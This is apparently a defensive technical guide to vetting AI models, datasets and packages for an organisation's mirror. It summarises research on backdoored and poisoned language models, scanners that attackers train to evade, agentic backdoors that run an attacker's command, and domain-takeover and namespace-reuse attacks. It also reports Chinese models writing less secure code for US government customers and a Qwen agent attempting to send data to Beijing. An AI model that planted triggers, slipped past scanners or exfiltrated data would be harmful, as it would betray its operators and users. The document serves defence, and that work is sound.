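Some triggers may be detectable without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation on the weights that ranks every token in the vocabulary by how likely it is to belong to a trigger. The calculation ranked a correct token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, GPT-2-medium and SmolLM2-360M. It still succeeded in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker avoided changing the layers that the calculation uses.

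It failed against attackers who knew about it. When the researchers trained two backdoored models to keep the calculation's result low, it found neither trigger. The backdoors still worked every time, and the models' normal accuracy did not change. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise warn that an attacker could make their scanner less effective by training a model to ignore near-misses of its trigger. As with pickle scanners, published success rates apply mainly to attackers who have not prepared for the scanner.

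If somebody has uploaded a copy of a well-known model, the mirror can compare its hashes, or the weights themselves, with the original developer's release. An exact match rules out later tampering with the weights, including any kind of added backdoor, but it doesn't show that the original was harmless.

A fine-tuned model is supposed to differ from the original, so comparing the two can't distinguish a planted backdoor from legitimate training. Compressed copies, including most GGUF files, also differ from the full-size weights. The mirror's operators can download the developer's full-size release and compress it themselves, which is more reliable than trying to verify a volunteer's copy.

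### Country of origin as an admission rule

Because technical checks can miss a backdoor, some organisations decide whether to allow a model partly by who made it. The most common such rule is a ban on Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, after an investigation that began in April. Its examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

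The report makes 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- building an American open-weight AI programme
- setting a standard for where models come from
- creating an AI bill of materials, a list of the AI components in a product
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
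- evaluating Chinese models systematically.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which the United States later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. It expects the models to be harder to trace, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. It also warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how they behave. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that widespread use of these models would give the Chinese government leverage and spread security weaknesses even if officials did nothing.

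Because backdoor detection is weak, an organisation has good reason to consider a model's origin. If it can't verify the model's behaviour, it has to rely partly on the developer, and a hostile government may be able to put pressure on that developer. A rule based on origin also takes little work to enforce if the organisation has not yet built anything on the models it excludes.

However, a model's origin is a poor guide to whether a particular file has a backdoor. Anyone who can fine-tune an open model can add a backdoor and upload the result. Bullwinkel and colleagues made their backdoored models from releases by three American developers (Google, Meta and Microsoft) and DeepSeek. A rule that admitted every model with an American developer's name would also admit altered copies of American models.

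The origins of many models are also hard to trace. Luria (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries* that 70% of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese one. Cursor's own coding model, for example, is based on Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Townsend (2026) describes in *Think You’ve Eliminated Chinese AI?* Cisco research that found country labels can hide a model's earlier sources and the behaviour it inherited from them.

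A mirror that uses an origin rule should therefore apply it to a model's whole ancestry. Publishers on Hugging Face can name the model they started from, but they may omit it or get it wrong. Comparing weights can reveal some undeclared ancestors, because a fine-tuned model's weights often stay close to the original's. It won't reveal that a developer trained a new model on a Chinese model's answers.

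### Is there a backdoor in any widely used model?

The best evidence of suspicious behaviour in popular models comes from tests of code quality. In May 2026 the US government contractor Booz Allen tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in more than 2,800 trials. The researchers kept each programming task the same and changed only the description of the customer, according to the company's *What’s in America’s Code Technical Appendix*.

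Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) found that three of the four Chinese models wrote less secure code when the customer was a US government body. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was the worst, and its vulnerability score rose by 130%. Kimi K2.5 performed best of the Chinese models and showed no such change. Claude's score improved by 18%, so a model can respond to the customer's identity even if nobody planted a harmful trigger.

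Luria's company, Hirundo, found a smaller difference in Qwen3-Coder in October. The apps the model wrote for a US defence contractor could be hacked 70% of the time, compared with 59% for a Chinese one, a relative increase of 19%, according to a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *中国AlibabaのAI「Qwen3-Coder」、米防衛企業向けと指定すると生成アプリの70％でサイバー攻撃が成立*. Most of the apps were unsafe in both cases. Hirundo says it removed the difference by altering the weights to remove the model's alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Hirundo sells this treatment, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

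Neither study shows that anyone planted a backdoor. Booz Allen, which favours banning Chinese models from government and critical infrastructure, says it has no proof that the flaws are intentional. They could come from associations in the training data. For an organisation deciding whether to use Qwen3-Coder, the cause matters less than the quality of the code, which it can measure on its own tasks.

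Many people also suspected a backdoor when a Qwen model tried to upload data to a server in Beijing. The security company Check Point replayed the moment 64 times for *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The attempt alone doesn't prove there was a backdoor, because AI agents also send data to the wrong place by mistake. Researchers have built most of the publicly demonstrated backdoors in language models. This is only weak evidence that popular models have none, because current methods easily miss backdoors.

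### What a mirror can certify

A mirror can certify that weights are the exact version it tested, that they match the developer's release, and that they passed named tests on a certain date, but not that they have no backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the company's scanner as one component of a wider defence. A mirror's record of a clean result should list the kinds of trigger the scanner looks for. Before relying on a scanner, operators can measure its detection rate on *ToxScreen*'s models, which have up to 70 billion parameters.

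Approval should also depend on what the model will do. If a model only summarises public documents for a person to read, a backdoor can do limited harm. An agent with passwords and internet access could do much more harm, so it needs testing with the same instructions, tools and compressed weights that staff will use. The mirror can't run all of those tests, because each team sets up its agents differently.

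Some protection has to operate while the model is running. *SilentCall* proposes checking an agent's actions before they take effect, which requires no knowledge of the trigger. For example, a check could stop any attempt to send credentials to an unfamiliar address. But such checks can fail if the harmful action looks normal. *SilentCall* cites an attack that disguised stolen data as an ordinary search request and got past two common filtering tools. Giving the agent fewer credentials is more dependable, because a backdoored model can't leak credentials it doesn't have. Code from a model should go through the same security review as code from a person, which can catch some deliberate flaws as well as accidental ones.

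## How are datasets screened?

An organisation that fine-tunes a clean model can give it a backdoor by accident if someone has planted bad examples in the training data. A dataset can also do harm before training starts, by running code or by bringing in material that the organisation should not hold. Before a mirror serves a dataset, its operators need to answer three questions:

- Can opening the dataset run code?
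- Does its content include anything harmful?
- Can it change after someone has approved it?

### Datasets that run code

Hugging Face's datasets library, which downloads and opens datasets in Python, used to support loading scripts, which were Python programs in a dataset's repository that fetched the raw files and arranged them into a table. Like a model's custom Python files, these scripts ran with the user's permissions. Hugging Face had to turn off its website's previews of scripted datasets because of abuse, according to the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*. The thread advises publishers to remove the script and upload their data as CSV (a plain-text table) or Parquet (a compact format for large tables).

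In 2025 Hugging Face dropped support for loading scripts in version 4.0.0 of its datasets library, which now stops with an error if it finds one. In the thread *Cannot load Conll2003*, someone who hit this error with a well-known language dataset was advised either to load a copy without a script from a different account or to go back to version 3.6.0. A mirror can rule out the downgrade by refusing versions older than 4.0.0. The copy is a better solution, but it needs its own review because it comes from someone other than the original publisher.

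Other software may still run such scripts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on the company's servers in July 2026 through a loader of this kind and a flaw in the handling of dataset settings.

Some datasets contain pickle files. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, saves ordinary numbers in a simple layout but uses pickle for arrays of other Python objects. Since 2019 it has blocked loading those arrays by default, though a user can turn the protection off. Datasets need pickle less than models do because text and numbers fit easily into a table, so a mirror can usually block pickle files in datasets.

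Parquet files hold no instructions, but the parser, the program that reads them, is complicated and can have flaws. Wu's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025) disclosed on April 1, 2025 that a malicious file could run code through Apache's Parquet library for Java. The flaw was in how one module read the file's description of the table's columns. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30065* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

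The first fix, version 1.15.1, limited the file to code from a list of trusted packages, but an attacker could still misuse some of that code, so Apache released version 1.15.2. According to Apache's advisory on the second flaw, a program was at risk only if it used two particular ways of reading the data, so many programs with the vulnerable version were probably safe.

In September 2026 Apache disclosed another Parquet flaw, which affects encrypted files. Such a file can specify the server that holds its decryption keys, and some programs would send an access token to that server without checking who owned the server.

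A mirror can avoid most of these problems by accepting datasets only as plain text, CSV, JSON or Parquet, along with ordinary image and audio files, and refusing scripts and pickles. An isolated, offline machine, like the one that converts pickled models, should first open each file with an up-to-date parser.

The isolated machine can then copy the table into a new file for the mirror to serve. For a Parquet dataset, the new file can leave out the original's metadata, where an attacker would have put the malicious description in the 2025 attack.

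If an important dataset is available only with a loading script, a reviewer can read the script, run it on the isolated machine and keep the resulting table. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google paper (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), recommends tracking every such transformation, because each one produces a different dataset. As with a converted model, the mirror should record the hashes of the original and converted files and the version of the program that did the conversion.

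### Passwords and keys

Web pages and published code often contain passwords and access keys that their owners forgot to remove. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a search of the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers train on. Leon's company, Truffle Security, ran its scanner TruffleHog on all 400 terabytes and found 11,908 working passwords and keys on 2.76 million pages, including one key that appeared 57,029 times.

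TruffleHog counted a secret as working only if it could log in with it. A mirror can skip this test, which would not work on an isolated machine, and mask everything that looks like a key, since a model rarely needs the real characters. Masking also removes expired keys, which Leon argues can teach a model the bad habit of writing passwords into code.

A mirror should run its own scan for secrets even if the model hub already runs one. Hugging Face scans with TruffleHog, but *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found 2,934 different exposed tokens in the source code of 3,209 apps on the site. That figure is for apps rather than datasets, so it shows only that secrets can get past the hub's scanning.

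Datasets can contain secrets that a scanner cannot read. AI companies may hide a model's reasoning from users but return it with the answer in an unreadable block, and some published conversation logs include these blocks. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that researchers recovered the contents of blocks in public datasets and found 182 credentials and 367 items of personal data. The method stopped working after the researchers told the companies about it. A mirror can delete the blocks from conversation datasets because they are useless for ordinary training.

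### Personal data

Automatic cleaning can leave a lot of personal data in a large dataset. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that at least 136,000 of the images showed people's résumés. A scanner that searches only the captions would miss a passport number in a photograph, so the mirror also needs software that reads text in images.

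CommonPool's download program blurs faces by default, but Hong and colleagues estimated that it misses at least 100 million real ones. In the curators' own test, the face detector found 90.5% of faces, which leaves nearly one in ten visible in a dataset of billions of images. The dataset also lists the positions of the detected faces, which would help anyone who wanted to extract them.

Before relying on a privacy filter, a mirror's operators should estimate how many items the filter will miss in the whole dataset. A smaller dataset may be better if the project doesn't need billions of images.

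### Illegal images

LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.86 billion image links and captions, included over a thousand images of child sexual abuse, according to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026). Its creators had collected links from across the web with little selection. They withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a version without the links to the detected images in August 2024, as Hong and colleagues recount.

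The usual check for child abuse images compares a fingerprint of each image in the dataset with lists of known abuse images that child-protection organisations maintain. It cannot find images not yet on a list. Possessing such an image is a crime in many countries, so an organisation should arrange access to a list and take legal advice before it downloads a large collection from the web. Staff should not open suspected images to verify a match.

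### Licence terms

A dataset's licence may not cover everything in it. CommonPool's licence permits commercial use, but Hong and colleagues point out that it applies only to the table of links and captions. The photographers and other owners keep their rights in the images. A licence rule that checks only the repository's label would approve the whole collection.

The owners' wishes may also have changed since the dataset's creators collected the data. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) cites a finding that up to 45% of the previously accessible content in major datasets became restricted between August 2023 and January 2024. CommonPool uses copies of the web from 2014 to 2022, before many sites added restrictions on AI training. The mirror should therefore record the terms for the collection separately from those for its contents. If the terms for the contents are unknown, a lawyer should decide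 whether the organisation can use the contents.

### The 250-document study

Poisoned examples are harder to find than passwords because they may contain nothing harmful to read. The harm comes from what a model learns from them.

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study described below. Larger models usually have more training text, so by this measure an attacker would need even more documents to poison them. This suggested that large models were fairly safe.

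*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025) reports that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

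The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter models.

Few organisations train a language model from scratch, so Souly and colleagues' second set of experiments, on fine-tuning, is more relevant to most mirrors. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on data that taught it to obey harmful requests if they came with a trigger. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. A team therefore can't make a suspect dataset safe by mixing it with a lot of clean data.

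The study is limited because writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and because the researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate test, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Anthropic also argues that getting any poisoned documents into a particular dataset was already a bigger obstacle for attackers than the number they needed.

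### What later studies found

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a public web page would end up in training data. They simulated this on stored copies of pages and did not post anything. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of the planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages passed the usual quality filters:

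0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

This share of pages is small, but larger than Wikipedia's share of one major training dataset (0.067%). Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed the gibberish type of poison but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean data to train them into agents that type commands on a computer. From the poisoned data, the agents learned to run an attacker's program when a request contained certain ordinary-looking text. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of such requests. The poisoned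 models scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

That attack used roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500 documents with a weaker trigger, a rare string of characters. The agent then issued the command at least once for 1.4% of the requests, compared with 20% at the full amount of poison. The lower figure is uncertain because it comes from a single training run, but it suggests that 250 documents is not a threshold for every kind of backdoor.

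The two studies also had opposite results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models retained more of the poison's effect after clean training. Graf and colleagues, who planted preferences for one company over another, found that larger models retained less. After instruction tuning, the effect was about 40% of its earlier strength in a model with 65 million parameters and under 15% in one with 709 million. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that sensitivity to poison also depends on how far training has progressed. Using any of these results to calculate a safe amount of poison for a particular model would be unwise.

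### Checking a random sample

A common way to check a large dataset is to have people read a random sample. This works poorly when the number of poisoned documents is small. Suppose that 250 of a dataset's 10 million documents are poisoned. The chance that any one document is clean is 0.999975, so the chance that a sample of 10,000 contains at least one poisoned document is:

1 − 0.999975¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

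The table gives the chance of finding the poison with samples of different sizes. The last column assumes that reviewers recognise only half of the poisoned documents they read.

| Documents read | Chance that the sample contains a poisoned one | Chance of finding one if reviewers recognise half |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 10,000 | 22% | 12% |
| 50,000 | 71% | 47% |
| 120,000 | 95% | 78% |

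At one minute per document, 120,000 documents would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person.

Sampling is much more useful for the small datasets that organisations often use for fine-tuning. If 250 of 10,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 120 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewers still have to recognise it, which is easy if the example is gibberish but may not be if it is a normal-looking answer to a normal-looking question.

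Reviewers can improve their chances of finding poisoned documents by sampling each contributor or website separately. An attacker who controls only a few sources has to put many poisoned documents in each, so a modest sample from every source is more likely to include some.

### Automatic filters for poisoned examples

Automatic filters can check every document, but many look for unusual text, and poisoned text may not seem unusual. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested a filter that flags text that is hard for a language model to predict. At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, it caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others, fewer than it would have caught by flagging 5% of the examples at random.

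The filter did so badly because the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. A second filter, which flags examples that a model finds hard to learn, failed for a similar reason. Reversing the filters would have worked much better on some of these datasets. But a mirror's operators would not know in advance whether to reverse a filter, and an attacker could write examples that score in the middle of the range.

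*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three other detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. In most tests, these methods found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were well written, relevant to the subject and not harmful in themselves.

Examining how each example would change the model during training gave better results. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that does this. It found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack tested, and models trained on the remaining data had no working backdoor. In several cases it also discarded more clean examples than a rival filter, which is acceptable if the team has data to spare. The tests did not show how well the filter would work against poison designed to evade it.

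This type of filter needs the model that the organisation plans to train. The training team is therefore better placed to run it than the mirror, which may serve the same dataset to several teams with different models.

A filter also has to catch nearly all the poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 2,500 and the filter removes 90% of them, 250 remain, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they take effect, as *SilentCall* also proposes. A mirror's operators can help by preferring datasets whose contributors are known and recording where each part of a dataset came from.

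### Datasets that change after approval

Publishers distribute many large image datasets as tables of links and captions, and each user runs a program that downloads the images from the original sites. This avoids the cost of storing the images and some of the copyright problems, but the owner of a site can change an image at any time. Two people who download from the same list a year apart may therefore get different datasets.

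Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) how an attacker could tamper with a dataset distributed as a list of image addresses. Some of the listed sites eventually close, and anyone can buy their expired domain names and put different images at the old addresses. For $60 a year at 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000. In the researchers' tests, altering 1,000 images was enough to make a model misidentify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

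To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought several expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted the requests, without supplying any images. They estimated that they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

Publishers can protect users by including a hash of each image for the download program to check. Only two of the 13 datasets that Carlini and colleagues listed had such hashes, and most download programs ignored them. After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the original ten adopted the recommended checks.

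Hash checks also reject files with harmless changes. For example, a website may resize its images or save them in a new format, which changes their hashes. Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M's images with the originals by appearance and found that 183 million, or about 45%, had changed noticeably by August 2022, less than a year after the original download. None of the changes they examined looked malicious. A team that required exact matches would have lost at least that much of the dataset.

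Publishers still release datasets as lists of links. *Theia* (2026) describes researchers who used such a list to download part of Incidents1M, a collection of disaster photographs. When a link was dead, their program replaced it with another from the remaining 1.7 million. The program also checked that each file was a complete image, but this could not confirm that it was the image the publisher had seen. Anyone who repeated the download later, when more links had died, would get a different set of images.

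The best protection is for the mirror to download the images once, screen them, and store its own copies with a hash for each file. Everyone in the organisation then trains on the same data, whatever happens to the original sites. *Public Domain 12M* stores copies of its images for the same reason. For a dataset on Hugging Face, the mirror should approve a single commit, as it does for a model.

Storage is the main obstacle to mirroring large datasets. The images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes, although many projects need only a small part of such a collection. If even that part is too large to store, the mirror can keep just the hashes and check later downloads against them, though some images will fail the check.

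A matching hash or signature does not show that the original data was safe, as the Australian guidance warns. Carlini and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, which publishes regular copies of all its articles. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if the copying program reaches a vandalized page before they do, the bad text stays in that copy permanently. Everyone who downloads that copy gets the vandalism, and the file's hash still matches.

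A hash also stays the same when people discover a problem with the file. A copy of the LAION-5B list from before December 2023 still matches its original hash, even though it contains links to illegal images. The mirror therefore has to check its stored datasets against withdrawal notices and updated lists of known illegal images, and replace any that fail.

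## How can an organisation show that it uses what it vetted, and withdraw it later?

An organisation approves particular files for its mirror, but developers usually request a package, model or dataset by name. To show that it runs what it vetted, the organisation needs records that link each approval to the files on its machines. It needs the same records to withdraw a file if it later finds that the approval was a mistake.

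### Hashes and fixed versions

For packages, a lockfile can link what was vetted to what is installed if it includes a hash for each file. According to pip's *Secure installs*, pip makes no checks against remote tampering by default. With the `--require-hashes` setting, it refuses any file whose hash is not in the team's own list. The setting is all-or-nothing, so the list must also cover indirect dependencies. Installing transformers and its 16 dependencies would require at least 17 hashes, and more if the team uses several operating systems, because wheels built for different systems have different hashes. The team should take the hashes from the mirror's approved copies, because a list made from the files currently on PyPI could include the hash of a malicious release.

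For a model or dataset on Hugging Face, the equivalent is a fixed commit. A program that requests a repository by name alone gets its latest version. The publisher can also move a branch or tag to different files, so requesting one by name is no safer. The table shows what happens to two programs that download the same model directly from Hugging Face.

| Day | Event | Program that requests the name | Program that requests commit 4f1c |
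|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The organisation approves commit 4f1c | Gets 4f1c | Gets 4f1c |
| Wednesday | The publisher edits the chat template, which creates commit 9b07 | Gets 9b07, which nobody has reviewed | Gets 4f1c |
| Friday | The publisher deletes the repository | Gets an error | Gets an error |

The attacker behind two of the malicious GGUF models made a change like Wednesday's. A mirror with its own copy of 4f1c would protect both programs from that change and from Friday's deletion.

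A commit covers only the files in its own repository. If a model's settings refer to Python code in another repository, that code needs its own fixed commit. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the images at those addresses can also change while the list stays the same.

### Reused account names

A Hugging Face model's full name combines the publisher's account name with the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers in the security company Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 team, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that this name is a poor guide to who published a model, because anyone could register an account name after its owner had deleted the account.

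In a fictional example, a company called DentalAI publishes a model called toothfAIry and later deletes its account. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious toothfAIry. Any program that still requests DentalAI/toothfAIry gets the attacker's model.

Users might notice a deletion, because the model stops loading until the attacker replaces it. A transfer is harder to spot. If another company buys DentalAI and takes over its models, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and programs keep working. Once DentalAI's account is gone, an attacker can register the name, which ends the redirect and sends those requests to the attacker's malicious model.

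The researchers found models whose authors' accounts had been deleted in the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each service, they took over one of the deleted account names and gained access to the machine that ran their replacement model. They also found thousands of open-source projects that used names an attacker could register. A mirror should therefore also vet models from a cloud provider's catalogue.

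Requesting a fixed commit prevents the swap, because the attacker's repository can't offer different files under the old commit. A rule that admits everything from a named account gives no protection. After Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem in February 2025, Google began checking daily for models whose authors had disappeared and blocking their deployment. A mirror can run the same check on its approved models and hold any model whose name redirects to a different account.

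### Signatures and attestations

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded, but not who made the file. A digital signature can show who made it, because the publisher signs the file with a private key and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Keeping a private key safe for years is a lot of work. Hugging Face has let publishers sign with long-lived keys, but Chaudhuri and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few did, probably for this reason. Sigstore, a free signing service, uses temporary keys instead.

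1. A project registers its release pipeline with PyPI as a trusted publisher, giving its code repository and the workflow file that runs the release.
2. When the pipeline runs, the build service (usually GitHub's) gives it a temporary proof of identity.
3. Sigstore checks the proof and issues a certificate for a temporary signing key. The certificate contains the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.
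4. The pipeline signs an attestation that contains the package file's name and hash.
5. The signature goes into Rekor, Sigstore's public log, and PyPI stores the attestation with the file.
6. The mirror downloads both, checks that the file's hash matches the attestation, and verifies the signature and certificate. It then checks that the repository and workflow are the ones it expects for that package.

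*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says this design makes keys much easier to manage and releases easier to audit. The last check in step 6 is essential because an attacker can get a valid signature for their own repository. The model-signing command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* likewise requires the user to state whose signature to expect.

A mirror can learn a signer's expected identity from a package's earlier releases, but it shouldn't compare every detail. Santos-Grueiro tested a rule that raised an alert whenever any part of the signer's identity changed. It flagged 125 of 165 packages (75.8%), largely because many projects sign each release from a new tag. Ignoring branches and tags cut this to 23 packages (13.9%). He recommends requiring the same repository and workflow file, accepting any tag, and checking the branch only for projects that sign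 from maintenance branches.

A lockfile can store the expected identity too. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that Python's standard lockfile format has a place to record each file's publisher. If that information disappears when someone updates the lockfile, an attacker may have uploaded the new release directly, but there are also innocent explanations. Of 188 packages in Santos-Grueiro's samples that had used attestations or similar evidence, 19 later had a stable release without it. A mirror should hold such a release for review instead of treating it as malware.

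### How common are attestations?

Estimates of how common attestations are vary widely because researchers count different things. PyPI reports that 17% of uploads in 2025 included an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examined the latest release of packages on PyPI, npm and two other registries, and found attestations or similar records for only 2.0 to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Among npm packages with regular releases, Santos-Grueiro found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. About 40% of the PyPI packages in three of his samples had an attestation on at least one release.

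The low figures probably include many packages that nobody has updated since attestations became available. Santos-Grueiro's figures are a better guide to the packages an organisation is likely to use. Even so, a mirror that required an attestation for every package would block most of PyPI.

Adoption of attestations should keep growing because, according to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing and PyPI's standard release script for GitHub produce them automatically.

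### What provenance can show

Provenance is a record of a file's inputs and build process. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard for judging how far to trust such records. Its *Build* section defines four levels.

| Level | What the publisher provides | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A record of the build, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong code |
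| 2 | A record that a hosted build service generates and signs | Changes to the package after the build |
| 3 | The same, from a service that isolates builds from one another and keeps signing keys away from build scripts | Tampering during the build |

According to SLSA, a Level 1 record is trivial to forge. Records at Level 2 and above offer protection only if the mirror verifies them.

None of these levels shows that the source code is safe, and a hijacked release pipeline can sign a malicious file, as LiteLLM's did.

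An attestation check could have caught two of the four malicious releases in the December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, which makes YOLO image models. The first two came through the project's own pipeline, so the check would have passed them. The attacker uploaded the other two with a stolen PyPI token and without attestations, so a mirror that required attestations could have refused them. Martin-Jones writes in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that attestations also let responders audit the attacker's activity afterwards.

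A more demanding check is to rebuild a package from its public source code and compare the result with the published file. Solarin and colleagues tried to do this automatically for 34,005 packages, ignoring harmless differences such as timestamps. For PyPI packages without attestations, their program completed 49.1% of the rebuilds, and 64.6% of those matched:

0.491 × 0.646 ≈ 0.32, or 32%

The results imply that about 75% of PyPI packages with attestations matched. The information in the attestations accounted for only 3.6 percentage points of the difference. Most of the rest came from how those projects build and release their software.

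Some rebuilds failed because the provenance was misleading. A pipeline might change the code, for example to update the version number, while the provenance still gives the commit from before the change. Differences in build tool versions were an even more common cause.

Rebuilt packages matched their published versions far less often when they contained compiled code than when they were written only in Python. A mirror could rebuild the pure-Python packages that normally match and hold back any release that doesn't.

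### Signing models

In 2025 OpenSSF released a tool and a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the format treats a model as a set of files. The signer lists the hash of every file, including weights and settings, then signs the list and saves it separately. If somebody changes any file, such as the chat template, verification fails. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or their own keys.

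NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. However, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle shows that an uploaded model is the one its developer trained. They recommend signing a model during training and checking the signature every time it is used, including when someone builds another model from it.

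A mirror will often have to change files in ways that invalidate the publisher's signature. If it removes a pickle file or converts the weights to safetensors, its copy no longer matches the list the publisher signed. The mirror can verify the original before changing it, then sign the result with the organisation's own key.

The servers that run models can then refuse any model without the organisation's signature. This is probably the most direct way to show that they use only vetted models, and it works even if the original publisher didn't sign the model. But a signature stays valid after the organisation withdraws its approval, so the servers also need an up-to-date list of withdrawn models.

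### Bills of materials

To withdraw a package, model or dataset, an organisation has to know where it is used. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program, including indirect dependencies. Chaudhuri and colleagues illustrate its value with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a Java library called Log4j. Some programs contained the library up to twelve layers deep in their dependencies, where developers could easily overlook it. With a list for every program, a security team could have searched for the library's name.

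An AI bill of materials also has to cover models and datasets. For a model that an organisation has fine-tuned, a useful record might contain:

| Entry | What to record |
|---|---|
| The model | Its internal name, owner and file hashes |
| Its parent | The parent's name and commit, with hashes of the original and any converted copy |
| Training data | Each dataset's name, commit and hashes, and what the team removed |
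| Software | The lockfiles for training and for running the model |
| Checks | Each scanner's version, result and date, and who approved the model |
| Use | The services and machines that run it |

The training pipeline should write as much of this as possible automatically, because people forget to update records by hand.

### Where flagged models end up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) shows how many places an organisation may have to search. The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January. They searched GitHub for the models' exact names and used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from them and Spaces (apps hosted on the site) that used them.

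| Where they looked | Flagged models found | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 code repositories, with 21,313 references |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
| Declared parents of other models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

One sentiment-analysis model had more than 655,000 downloads. The researchers found it in 449 code repositories and 82 apps. Another 24 models were fine-tuned from it, and only four of those had switched to safetensors.

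The study is better evidence of how far models spread than of how dangerous they are, because a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The flagged model with the most fine-tuned versions was YOLO11, and scanners often raise false alarms on YOLO models. The flagged model with the most references in code was one of Hugging Face's own test models. However, the search could not cover private code or names that a program assembles while running.

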